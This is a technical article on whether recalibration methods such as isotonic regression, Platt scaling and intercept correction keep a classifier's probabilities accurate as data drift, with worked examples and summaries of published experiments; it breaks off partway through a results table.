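# Does recalibration keep a classifier's probabilities accurate as the data drift over time?

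## Calibrated probabilities and how drift spoils them

A probabilistic classifier takes the known facts about a case, such as a patient's age and blood tests or a borrower's income, and estimates the probability of some event. Hospitals use such classifiers to estimate the risk of death or kidney injury, lenders to estimate the risk of default, and advertising platforms to estimate the chance of a click. A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the event occurs, so that about 20% of the cases it rates at 20% have the event. Formally, with f(X) for the prediction on inputs X and Y = 1 for the event, calibration means that P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s for every value s that the classifier produces. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* that judging a forecaster's calibration takes a large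 and varied set of forecasts rather than a single case.

Discrimination is a separate property: how well the model ranks cases that have the event above cases that do not. Its usual measure, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly drawn case with the event has a higher score than a randomly drawn case without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can rank well and still give wrong probabilities, as in these forty invented cases:

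| Forecast | Cases | Events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 60% | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 80% | 10 | 7 | 70% |

Pairing each of the ten events with each of the thirty non-events gives 300 pairs. The forecasts give the event a higher probability than the non-event in 260 of them, counting ties as half, so the AUC is 0.87. But the probabilities are too high in every row. The average forecast is 50%, while the event happened in 25% of cases.

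The AUC cannot detect this fault because it depends only on how the probabilities are ordered. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUC would stay the same, but no woman would reach the threshold for advanced surgery. ADNEX has a milder form of this problem in practice. Its developers used patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. Among 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, its AUC was 0.91, but 23% more tumours were malignant than its probabilities implied.

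Such errors change decisions. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC than QRISK2-2011, 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while the well-calibrated QRISK2-2011 would select 110.

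### Measuring calibration

The basic tool for checking calibration is the reliability diagram. The analyst groups cases into bins by predicted probability, then plots the observed frequency of the event in each bin against the average prediction. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, whereas the four rows of the table all fall below it. The diagram shows where on the probability scale the errors lie and whether the predictions are too high or too low, but it needs a lot of data. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues cites a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a precise curve. A single month of data may not include that many events if the outcome is rare.

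Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed frequency in bin b − average prediction in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total. For the table, ECE is (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.25. Because ECE uses absolute values, a model whose predictions were too low by the same amounts would also get 0.25, though doctors relying on it would undertreat their patients instead of overtreating them.

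ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model rates half its cases at 30% and half at 40%, and the event happens in 20% of the cases rated 30% and in 50% of those rated 40%. With a separate bin for each value, ECE is 0.10. With one bin for both, the average prediction and the observed frequency are each 35%, and ECE is zero. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) gives a real example, in which the diagram for 92 daily rain forecasts at Niamey, Niger, changed drastically as the number of equal-width bins went from 9 to 10 to 11. According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the number of bins that gives the least biased estimate grows with the sample, which complicates comparisons between busy and quiet months. And as Silva Filho and colleagues note, a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving every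 case the base rate (the share of all cases that have the event), even though its predictions then can't tell cases apart.

Medical statisticians often report two numbers from a logistic regression. Write logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) for the log odds of a prediction p. The calibration slope is the coefficient b in the fit

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × logit(p)

and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk cases and too low for low-risk ones; a slope above 1 means that they are too timid. For the calibration intercept, the analyst holds b at 1 and fits only a. The ideal is 0, and a negative value means predictions that are too high overall. The forecasts in the table have a calibration intercept of about −1.35 and a slope close to 2, so they are much too high on the whole and also too bunched together.

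These two numbers show the direction of the error and need no bins, but they miss errors with more complicated shapes. An intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee a curve close to the diagonal, according to the 2019 paper. The slope alone shows even less, because it is exactly 1 when all predictions are too high by the same amount in log odds. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 papers using the slope still explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

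The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1; lower is better. It mixes calibration with other things, and a decomposition that goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates them. Let a model produce a limited number of distinct values z_j, with n_j cases at each, an observed frequency of o_j among those cases, and an overall base rate of π. Then

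Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_j (z_j − o_j)² − (1/N) Σ n_j (o_j − π)² + π(1 − π)

The terms are, in order, reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration error, so a small value is good, despite its name. Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies spread around the base rate, and it lowers the score because a wide spread means the model separates cases well. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate.

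For the table, reliability is 0.075, resolution 0.0725 and uncertainty 0.1875, so the Brier score is 0.19. Giving all forty cases a probability of 25% would score 0.1875, so by this measure the model is slightly worse than this constant forecast, despite its AUC of 0.87. Changing the model's four probabilities to 0, 10, 20 and 70% would lower its score to 0.115.

Dimitriadis and colleagues, who compute the terms with a fitted curve instead of bins, found something similar at Niamey. A leading European weather model scored 0.266 there, worse than the 0.244 (the uncertainty) that a constant forecast of the base rate would have scored. The model separated wet days from dry ones better than a forecast built from past climate, with a resolution of 0.044 against 0.032, but its higher miscalibration, 0.066 against 0.022, more than outweighed that advantage.

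A falling Brier score is therefore poor evidence about calibration. *Probability calibration*, in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, warns that a model with a lower score may be worse calibrated if its discrimination is much better. The score can also improve while calibration gets worse if the event becomes rarer over time, because the score's uncertainty component falls from 0.16 at a base rate of 20% to 0.09 at 10%.

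### When only the inputs change

Drift is any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, P(X, Y). Its effect on a frozen model, one that nobody has altered since deployment, depends on which part of that distribution changes. In the literature that *Shift Happens* (2021) summarises, researchers distinguish covariate shift, where the inputs P(X) change but P(Y|X) stays fixed; prior probability shift, where the base rate P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays fixed; and concept shift, where the relation P(Y|X) itself changes. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, observe that real data rarely contain one of these shifts without the others. Considering each shift separately is still useful because they affect a model's probabilities very differently.

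A hospital's patients may become older while the risk at each age stays the same. Van Amsterdam (2024) proved in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that a model with the correct P(Y|X) at every x stays calibrated through such a change, provided that the new cases fall within the range of the old ones. The model's error is zero at each x, so its average error is zero however the cases are distributed across x. Discrimination can still change, because a population with more borderline cases is harder to rank.

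A model can be calibrated without giving the right probability at every x, as long as its errors cancel among cases with the same score. Suppose a model gives 30% to two equally common kinds of patient, whose true risks are 10% and 50%. Then 30% of these patients have the event, and the model is calibrated at that score. If the higher-risk patients grow to 80% of the group, the frequency rises to 42%, although no patient's own risk has changed. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, give the exact condition: when only the inputs change, the frequency of the event at each score stays the same if and only if the average true probability among cases with that score stays the same.

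Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, constructed a case in which recalibration did not keep probabilities accurate on a new population. They trained a deliberately imperfect neural network on synthetic data and recalibrated it using cases from the old population. Among cases given a probability of 70 to 80%, between 70 and 80% were positive in the old population, as they should be, but nearly all were positive in the new one. Recalibration also left the network worse calibrated on the new population than it had been before.

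ECE can also change even when the error at each score stays the same. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) gives an example with a single input x, where the true probability is 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and the model predicts 1/(1 + e^(−5x)). Both are 50% at x = 0, but at x = 0.5 the model predicts 92% and the true probability is 62%. If the population shifts from values of x around 0 to values around 0.5, the model is badly wrong on more cases and ECE rises, though the curve in the reliability diagram has not changed.

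### When the base rate changes

In the pure base-rate case the event becomes rarer or more common, while the cases with the event keep the same mix of features as before, and so do the cases without it. A test for influenza in a mild winter comes close. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of the event given x are

odds(Y = 1 | x) = [P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first bracket does not involve the base rate π, so only the second changes:

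new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

A classifier's outputs depend on the base rate in its training data. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) proposed a procedure for adjusting them to a new base rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives a rule for more than two classes, which multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

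If the base rate falls from 20% to 10%, its odds fall from 1/4 to 1/9, so the odds of each prediction should be multiplied by 4/9. A prediction of 50% has odds of 1, which become 4/9, or about 31%. A prediction of 20% has odds of 1/4, which become 1/9, or 10%. A prediction of 60% should become 40%, the largest gap in percentage points anywhere on the scale. Low predictions change by fewer points but by a larger proportion. A prediction of 5% should become 2.3%, so the frozen model's estimate is more than twice the correct risk.

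Every prediction is off by the same amount in log odds, ln(4/9), or −0.81. If the model was calibrated before the change, it now has a calibration intercept of −0.81 and a slope of 1. The adjustment removes only that offset, so any error the model already had stays the same size in log odds, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes. The AUC compares cases with the event to cases without it. Neither group has changed internally, so the AUC stays the same, by another theorem of van Amsterdam's, and monitoring it alone would not reveal the offset.

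All of this depends on P(X|Y) staying fixed. Van Amsterdam expects that to hold best for diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms used as inputs. For prognosis from risk factors, where the inputs help cause the outcome, a change in the inputs alone describes the drift better. The theory implies that AUC should vary more between settings for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. In 1,170 validations of 342 cardiovascular models, the variance of the relative change in AUC was about eight times as large for prognostic models. This is weak evidence, because only 11 of the models were diagnostic and the data included no measures of calibration. Reviews of diagnostic models also find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, which would not happen if P(X|Y) were constant.

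### When the relation itself changes

Sometimes the same inputs come to imply a different risk. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) give the example of in vitro fertilisation. European clinics began to transfer fewer embryos at a time and freeze more for later use, so a model fitted to earlier treatments may misestimate couples' chances of success. Such a change can harm calibration, discrimination or both, depending on whom it affects. If a new treatment cuts every patient's odds of death by a third, the predicted odds all become too high by the same factor, but the ranking of patients stays correct. If the treatment works only for patients under 60, only their predictions become too high, and the correct ranking changes too.

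### Repairs and how to test them

A common repair leaves the model unchanged and adds a calibration map, a function that turns the model's score into a corrected probability. The map can be a step function (isotonic regression) or a curve with an intercept and a slope (Platt scaling). Analysts should fit it on cases the model did not train on, because a model performs better on its training cases than on new ones. A map fitted to the training cases pushes probabilities too close to 0 and 1, according to the scikit-learn documentation.

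One-off calibration means fitting the map once, before deployment. It can remove errors that the model had at the start, but not those that drift adds later. Recalibration means refitting the map during deployment on newer labelled data, taken from a fitting window such as the latest quarter. It lags behind drift because outcomes take time to arrive, and a map fitted to last quarter's cases describes last quarter's population. Retraining means refitting the model itself, which needs more data and can change the ranking of cases as well as the probabilities. The 2019 paper suggests that updating may start with the intercept alone, and that full refitting should improve calibration if the sample is relatively large.

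An evaluator comparing these options has to keep the data in time order. The usual test in machine learning shuffles all the cases and holds out a random part for testing, so every period appears in both the fitting and test data. Suppose the base rate was 20% in one year and 10% in the next, with equal numbers of cases and no input that reveals the year. After shuffling, the base rate is about 15% in both sets. A recalibration map fitted on one set will predict about five percentage points too low on average for the first year and five too high for the second, but it will look well calibrated on the other set because these errors cancel. If the rate stays at 10%, the map will overpredict from its first day in use.

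A random split also removes the difference between one-off calibration and recalibration, because the test data are no later than the data used to fit the map. The map is also fitted to outcomes that nobody would have known at the time of the prediction. Holzinger and Colletti avoid these problems in their study of accuracy by dividing the timeline into periods, training on everything up to a given period and testing on each later period separately. A calibration map can be tested in a similar way by fitting it on the outcomes known by a certain date, testing it on the period that follows, and then moving the date forward.

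## How isotonic regression corrects probabilities and what it cannot correct

Isotonic regression rests on one assumption about the model: cases with higher scores are at least as likely to have the event as cases with lower scores. How much more likely they are, the method estimates from the data. Take n labelled cases in order of score, with outcomes y_1 to y_n coded 0 or 1. The method chooses the corrected probabilities r_1 to r_n that minimise

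Σ (y_i − r_i)², subject to r_1 ≤ r_2 ≤ … ≤ r_n

Without the constraint, the best choice would be r_i = y_i, which fits the data perfectly but is useless for new cases. The constraint forces the method to average the outcomes of neighbouring cases wherever those outcomes are not in the same order as the scores.

### Pooling by hand

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the exact solution. It first gives each case its own outcome as a value, then works through the cases from the lowest score to the highest. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the algorithm pools the two cases into a block and gives both their average. Suppose eight cases, in order of score, have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1:

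| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Pool cases 3 and 4 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Pool cases 5 and 6 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 |

The two pooled blocks both have the value 0.5, which the constraint allows, so cases 3 to 6 form a single step. Sometimes a newly pooled block has a lower value than the block before it, and the algorithm must pool those two as well. For example, with outcomes 1, 1, 0 in a row, the last two pool to 0.5, which is below the first 1, so all three pool to 2/3.

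There is also a direct formula, which Guntuboyina and Sen (2017) give in *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression*. The fitted value of case j is

min over v ≥ j of [max over u ≤ j of (average outcome of cases u to v)]

For the third case, the maxima for v = 3 to 8 are 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.67. The smallest is 0.5, as in the table.

Once the cases are sorted, the algorithm's running time is proportional to their number, so an operator can refit the map every month or even every hour. Labels are harder to obtain than computing time, but reusing those from the model's own training cases is especially harmful with isotonic regression. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) points out that a boosted model, which combines many weak classifiers, may rank every non-event in its training data below every event. An isotonic map fitted to those cases then returns only zeros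 and ones.

The fit determines the map only at the scores in the fitting data. A new case whose score falls inside a block gets that block's value. Between blocks, any non-decreasing choice fits equally well, and beyond the highest and lowest scores, software commonly extends the end values. If drift then pushes some scores above the highest in the fitting window, this convention gives all those cases the same probability, however much their risks differ.

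Isotonic regression sets each block's value to the frequency of the event among its cases. The calibration error on the fitting data is therefore always zero, as Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) prove in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*. It would be zero even for a map fitted to pure noise, so the map can only be tested on later cases. Any guarantee for those cases assumes that they come from the same distribution as the fitting data.

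### Ties, zeros and ones

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases, but it can give them the same probability. The eight cases form 16 pairs of an event and a non-event, and the original scores rank 13 of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.81. After the correction, 12 pairs are ranked correctly and four are tied. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. It rises because the algorithm pools cases where the scores had the order wrong. Berta and colleagues prove that isotonic regression never lowers the AUC on the data used to fit it. On new data, the AUC may fall a little, because a tie may join two cases that the model had ranked correctly.

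The fitted zeros and ones are a more serious problem. If the lowest-scoring case in the fitting data is a non-event, the bottom block has the value 0, and if the highest-scoring case is an event, the top block has the value 1. In the example, the map assigns these probabilities on the basis of only two cases at each end. Log loss, a common alternative to the Brier score, is the average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened). A single new event in the bottom block adds −ln(0), which is infinite, so the average is infinite too. The Brier score's penalty for the same mistake is at most 1. When the base rate is rising, events are especially likely to occur in a score range that had none in the fitting window.

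Berta and colleagues avoid this with Laplace smoothing, which in its usual form adds one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to every block. The two cases at the bottom then get 1/4 instead of 0, the two at the top get 3/4 instead of 1, and the middle block stays at 1/2.

Small blocks are unreliable even when their values are not 0 or 1. In *Reliably Calibrated Isotonic Regression*, Nyberg and Klami (2021) put a Bayesian credible interval around each block's value, starting from a uniform prior. A block with two events in two cases gets a 95% interval from about 37% to 100%. They also fitted a map to data on 200,000 visitors to an online shop, holding out a third for testing. Of the visitors, 4.8% bought something. Despite the large sample, the widest interval among the map's 45 blocks spanned more than 80 percentage points.

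When events are rare, the smallest blocks tend to lie at the high-probability end, where the shop most wants to know who will buy. Nyberg and Klami address this by repeatedly merging the least certain block with a neighbour until every interval is narrower than a set limit. With limits between 10 and 30 points, the AUC on the test data fell by less than 0.004% and the mean squared error rose by less than 0.03%, which suggests that much of the detail in the original map was noise.

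### Platt scaling and intercept-only correction

Platt scaling replaces the free-form steps with a curve that has two parameters. In terms of the model's prediction p and the corrected probability q, it is

logit(q) = a + b × logit(p)

This has the same form as the regression behind the calibration slope, except that the analyst uses the fitted line to change the predictions. An intercept a below 0 lowers all the predictions, and a slope b below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle. For models that produce a raw score s instead of a probability, s replaces logit(p).

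The curve is exactly right when the scores of events and non-events follow normal distributions with the same variance σ² and different means μ₁ and μ₀. Bayes' theorem then gives

log odds of the event = ln(π / (1 − π)) + [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ²] × [s − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2]

which is a straight line in s, with π again the base rate.

Some implementations apply Platt scaling to p itself, so that logit(q) = a + b × p. This version distorts probabilities that are already correct. For example, a fit that returns the correct values at 10%, 50% and 90% turns a prediction of 1% into about 6%. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that logistic calibration can make an already calibrated classifier worse. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) considers models whose developers discarded some non-events before training, which artificially raises the base rate. It proves that Platt scaling on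 the probabilities cannot properly correct even a perfect model of this kind. Applying Platt scaling to the log odds solves the problem, because undersampling shifts the log odds by a constant.

Intercept-only correction holds the slope at 1:

logit(q) = a + logit(p)

Fitting *a* by maximum likelihood makes the corrected probabilities in the fitting window add up to the number of events. This is the right correction when only the base rate has changed.

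The forty invented cases from the previous section, ten at each forecast, show how the three maps differ:

| Forecast | Observed | Intercept only | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| 40% | 10% | 15% | 6% | 10% |
| 60% | 20% | 28% | 24% | 20% |
| 80% | 70% | 51% | 69% | 70% |

The Brier score falls from 0.19 to 0.127 when only the intercept is adjusted, to 0.116 with Platt scaling and to 0.115 with isotonic regression. The intercept, a single parameter, gives most of the improvement here because the forecasts were mainly too high. Isotonic regression matches the observed frequencies exactly, but it lowers the score by only 0.001 more than Platt scaling, and some of the variation it fits is due to chance. For example, the first row has no events in ten cases, so Nyberg and Klami's interval for it would run from 0 to 24%.

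### How much data each method needs

According to the scikit-learn documentation, isotonic regression is prone to overfitting on small datasets but performs as well as Platt scaling or better with more than about 1,000 cases, a figure it attributes to a 2005 conference paper. This threshold is a rough guide to recalibration because it ignores how many of the cases are events. At a base rate of 1%, 1,000 cases contain about ten events, too few to estimate the upper part of a step function reliably. The online shop had far more than 1,000 cases and still ended up with blocks that were almost uninformative.

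If the true map is a smooth rising curve, the mean squared error of isotonic regression falls in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the number of cases, by the bounds that Guntuboyina and Sen review. The mean squared error of a plain average falls faster, as 1/n. Halving the typical error, which cuts the squared error to a quarter, therefore takes eight times as many cases for isotonic regression and four times as many for the average. If the true map has only a few flat steps, isotonic regression does nearly as well as the average.

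Sun, Song and Hero (2023) make a similar comparison in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* for a map that divides the scores into equally full bins and gives each bin its observed frequency. They assume that only the base rate has changed since the model was last calibrated on plentiful data. An analyst can adjust the old map to the new base rate or build a new map from scratch. Bringing the squared error below ε takes on the order of 1/ε new labels for the adjustment and ε^(−3/2) for the new map. Cutting the squared error to a hundredth therefore takes about 100 times as many labels for the adjustment and 1,000 times as many for the new map. But if the shape of the errors has also changed, the old map's shape is wrong, and more data on the base rate will not fix it.

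In the largest recent comparison, *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), Manokhin and Grønhaug tested 21 classifiers on 30 binary datasets. They fitted five kinds of calibrator on a held-back part of the training data and measured the results on a separate random fifth of the cases. Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.7% on average but slightly raised log loss. This would happen if it assigned some cases probabilities of exactly zero or one, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Platt scaling lowered log loss by 9.8% on average but helped in only 49.8% of runs, so a minority of large gains must account for much of the average.

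Two other methods did better. Beta calibration gives the curve a third parameter,

logit(q) = a × ln(p) − b × ln(1 − p) + c

and includes "no change" as a special case, with a = b = 1 and c = 0. It lowered log loss by 13.7% on average and helped in 67% of runs. Venn–Abers prediction, with an average reduction of 14.2%, is a variant of isotonic regression. For each new case it fits the map twice, first pretending that the case is a non-event and then that it is an event, which gives two probabilities p₀ and p₁. It combines them as p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁). If a ninth case scored higher than all eight in the earlier example, the two fits would give 2/3 and 1, and the combined probability would be 75% instead of 100%.

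For several of the strongest models, including CatBoost, calibration seldom lowered log loss and sometimes raised it. That result does not carry over directly to recalibration under drift. Manokhin and Grønhaug deliberately excluded shifts over time, so a model that was well calibrated at the start would be expected to stay that way. Their calibrated models also trained on fewer cases than the uncalibrated ones, because some of the data went to the calibrator, and this may explain part of the increase in log loss. Recalibrating a deployed model does not reduce its training data, since the new labels arrive after training. The weakness of plain isotonic regression under log loss probably does carry over, and drift should make it worse.

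### Choosing the fitting window

A longer fitting window provides more labels, but the extra ones are older. Suppose the base rate is near 10% and rises by one percentage point a month. At the end of each month, an analyst fits an intercept-style correction to the last w months, with m labelled cases in each, and applies it the following month.

Chance contributes a squared error of about 0.1 × 0.9 / (m w), the variance of a frequency estimated from m w cases. Drift adds a systematic error. The months in the window lie between 1 and w months before the month of use, or (w + 1)/2 months on average, so the correction is too low by 0.01 × (w + 1)/2. Together,

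squared error ≈ 0.09 / (m w) + (0.01 × (w + 1)/2)²

The square root gives the typical error in percentage points:

| Window | m = 100 a month | m = 500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 months | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 months | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 6 months | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 12 months | 6.6 | 6.5 |

With 500 cases a month, a one-month window is best. With 100, chance matters more and two months are best, narrowly ahead of three. At twelve months, nearly all the error comes from drift, so having five times as many labels hardly helps. The error of a one-month window cannot fall below one point, however many labels there are, because the base rate has changed by the time the correction is in use. If labels took a further three months to arrive, the typical error of the one-month window with 500 cases would rise from 1.7 points to 4.2.

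Han, Huang and Wang (2024) analyse the same trade-off in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*. If an average moves by at most Δ from one period to the next and there is one observation per period, the best window length is proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the resulting error is proportional to Δ^(1/3). If the drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the error doubles.

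The analyst rarely knows Δ. Han and colleagues' procedure compares the average over each window with the averages over all shorter ones. It treats any difference beyond what chance would explain as a sign of drift, then picks the window with the smallest sum of estimated drift and chance error. They prove that the result is as accurate as the best fixed window, up to a logarithmic factor. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) proves a similar guarantee for a broader class of learning problems. Both guarantees apply to the current period, but a calibration map has to work in the next one, so the lag adds further error.

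Isotonic regression needs a longer window than an intercept update because it estimates the height of each step mainly from the cases in that step's block, while the intercept is estimated from every case in the window. As a rough illustration, suppose the map has ten equal blocks, each with a frequency near 10% that rises by one percentage point a month. With 500 cases a month, each block gets 50. The same formula gives errors of 4.4 points for a one-month window, 3.4 for two months, 3.2 for three and 3.3 for four. The best window is therefore three months, compared with one for the intercept, and its error is almost twice as large.

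An analyst can fit the shape of the calibration map on a long window and its intercept on a short one. Sun and colleagues' two-stage method takes this approach, which works as long as the shape changes more slowly than the base rate.

### When the ranking is lost

A calibration map cannot add information that the score lacks, even with a better window or more labels. Suppose the relation between inputs and outcomes changes so much that the scores no longer help predict who will have the event. The event is then equally frequent at every score, so the best non-decreasing function is a flat line at the base rate, which isotonic regression will fit given enough data. The recalibrated model predicts the base rate for everyone, with an ECE close to zero and an AUC of 0.5.

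One of the 21 classifiers in Manokhin and Grønhaug's comparison gave every case the same probability, the share of events in its training data. It had the best average rank on a calibration index related to ECE.

A recalibrated model that gives everyone the same probability can be useless for decisions. A lender that rejects applicants with a default risk above 10% would reject everyone if that probability were 12% and accept everyone if it were 8%. A monthly chart of calibration error would not reveal the problem, so the AUC or the resolution term of the Brier score should be reported with it.

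Usually only part of the ranking is wrong. Suppose a hospital starts giving preventive treatment to patients with scores of 70%, and only 20% of them now have the event. Patients with scores of 40% get no treatment, and 40% of them still have the event. If the two groups are equally large, isotonic regression pools them and assigns both a probability of 30%, which is ten percentage points too high for the treated patients and ten too low for the others. Simple binning, which has no monotone constraint, could assign each group its own observed frequency and put them in the right order. In simulations in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014), isotonic regression did relatively poorly when the true relation between score and outcome was not monotone.

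Isotonic regression assigns every case the same probability when the scores' ranking is completely reversed, just as it does when the scores have lost all their information. For example, eight cases with the outcomes 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, ordered from lowest score to highest, pool into a single block at 0.5, even though low scores mostly go with outcome 1. Platt scaling can use that pattern by fitting a negative slope. A negative slope in a recalibration report is a strong reason to investigate the model or its data before relying on the corrected probabilities.

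### Errors that differ between subgroups

A calibration map sees only the score, so it has to give two patients with the same score the same corrected probability. Suppose a model is right to give 30% to a group of patients, half of them under 60. A new treatment then cuts the risk of the younger half to 10% and does nothing for the older half. The event now happens in 20% of the group, and any map fitted to these patients, isotonic or not, will move the prediction from 30% to 20%:

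| Patients with an original score of 30% | True risk now | Error before recalibration | Error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 10% | 20 points too high | 10 points too high |
| 60 and over | 30% | None | 10 points too low |

Overall, the predictions are calibrated again, and their mean squared distance from the true risks has halved. But the predictions for older patients, which were correct before recalibration, are now wrong. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above 25%, they will stop treating older patients who should still be treated.

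A separate map for each group solves the problem when the analyst knows which groups matter. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) describes a method that finds groups from the data by growing a decision tree on the inputs, then fits a separate logistic correction in each leaf. Because these corrections depend on the inputs as well as the score, they can change the ranking of cases, which makes the method more like retraining.

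Fitting a separate map for each group leaves fewer labels for each map. A clinic with 500 labelled cases a month and five equal groups has 100 a month for each group. If every group drifts as in the rising base rate example, the best window for each group's intercept lengthens from one month to two, and the typical error rises from 1.7 points to 2.6. Separate maps are worthwhile only where the groups' errors differ by more than this increase.

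## Corrections fitted once and left in place

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large test of how well one-off calibration holds up when the data change. Their correction was temperature scaling, which divides a neural network's raw scores by one fitted constant T before converting them into probabilities. With two classes, this is Platt scaling with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1/T:

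logit(q) = logit(p) / T

A constant above 1 pulls the probabilities towards the middle, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. Neither changes which class gets the highest probability.

Ovadia and colleagues chose T on ordinary validation data and kept it fixed while they altered the test data in graded steps. They rotated or shifted the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset by increasing amounts. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each to photographs from the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet datasets. They also used 37 million display advertisements from the company Criteo, for which the model predicts clicks, and replaced categorical features with random values at an increasing rate, which roughly imitates how categories appear and disappear over time.

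For the photographs, ECE compares the network's confidence in its chosen class with how often that choice is right. Temperature scaling kept ECE low under mild distortion, but ECE rose sharply as the distortion grew. The table gives the median ECE over the shifted versions of each dataset, with the upper quartile in brackets. The last column gives results for an ensemble, which averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

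| Dataset | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 (0.288) | 0.049 (0.180) | 0.037 (0.110) |
| ImageNet | 0.102 (0.164) | 0.072 (0.129) | 0.032 (0.053) |
| Criteo | 0.097 (0.135) | 0.113 (0.149) | 0.100 (0.141) |

The old correction was still better than no correction on the photographs, though it left an ECE of 0.18 or more in the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 shifts. On the advertisements, it was worse than no correction and also raised the median Brier score by about 1.6%. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the ranking of cases, so the harm must have come from worse calibration.

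### When an old correction does harm

A fixed correction can help or harm depending on how the drift relates to the error that the correction removes. Suppose that at deployment all predictions are too high by e in log odds, and that drift later adds a further error d. Without a correction, the error is e + d. A one-off correction removes e and leaves d, so it is an improvement as long as

|d| < |e + d|

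A correction fitted once always reduces the error if drift is in the same direction as the original error. If drift is in the opposite direction, the correction becomes harmful once drift has cancelled more than half of the original error. For example, suppose the predictions were originally too high by 0.5 and the correction removed that error. If drift then raises the predictions by 0.3 relative to the true values, the uncorrected predictions are too high by 0.8 and the corrected ones by 0.3. If drift lowers them by 0.3 instead, the uncorrected predictions are too high by only 0.2, while the corrected ones are too low by 0.3.

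The same reasoning applies to overconfidence. If the photograph networks were overconfident from the start, as image networks often are, and distortion made them more so, a constant above 1 would still help but correct too little. The Criteo result would follow if that network had been slightly underconfident on the validation data. The fitted constant would then have sharpened its predictions, and the shift would have made them overconfident. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits both results better than a general claim that old corrections are useless.

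### One-off isotonic regression on artificial data

Petej (2025), in *Protected Probabilistic Classification Library*, tested one-off isotonic regression directly, as a baseline for a method that updates after every outcome. The experiments used artificial datasets with 2, 3, 5 or 10 classes, five datasets for each number of classes. Each had 2,000 cases for training and calibration and 1,000 for testing. Petej trained five kinds of classifier and changed only the second half of each test set, in one of three ways:

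- keeping only cases in which one relevant feature was below zero, which changes the inputs;
- removing the cases of one class, which changes the base rates;
- swapping class labels, which changes the relation between inputs and outcomes.

ECE is averaged over all classifiers and datasets. It covers the probabilities of all classes here, including those to which the model assigns a low probability.

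| Change in half the test set | No correction | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling | Venn–Abers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.057 | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.025 |
| Inputs | 0.088 | 0.066 | 0.079 | 0.060 |
| Base rates | 0.074 | 0.065 | 0.076 | 0.061 |
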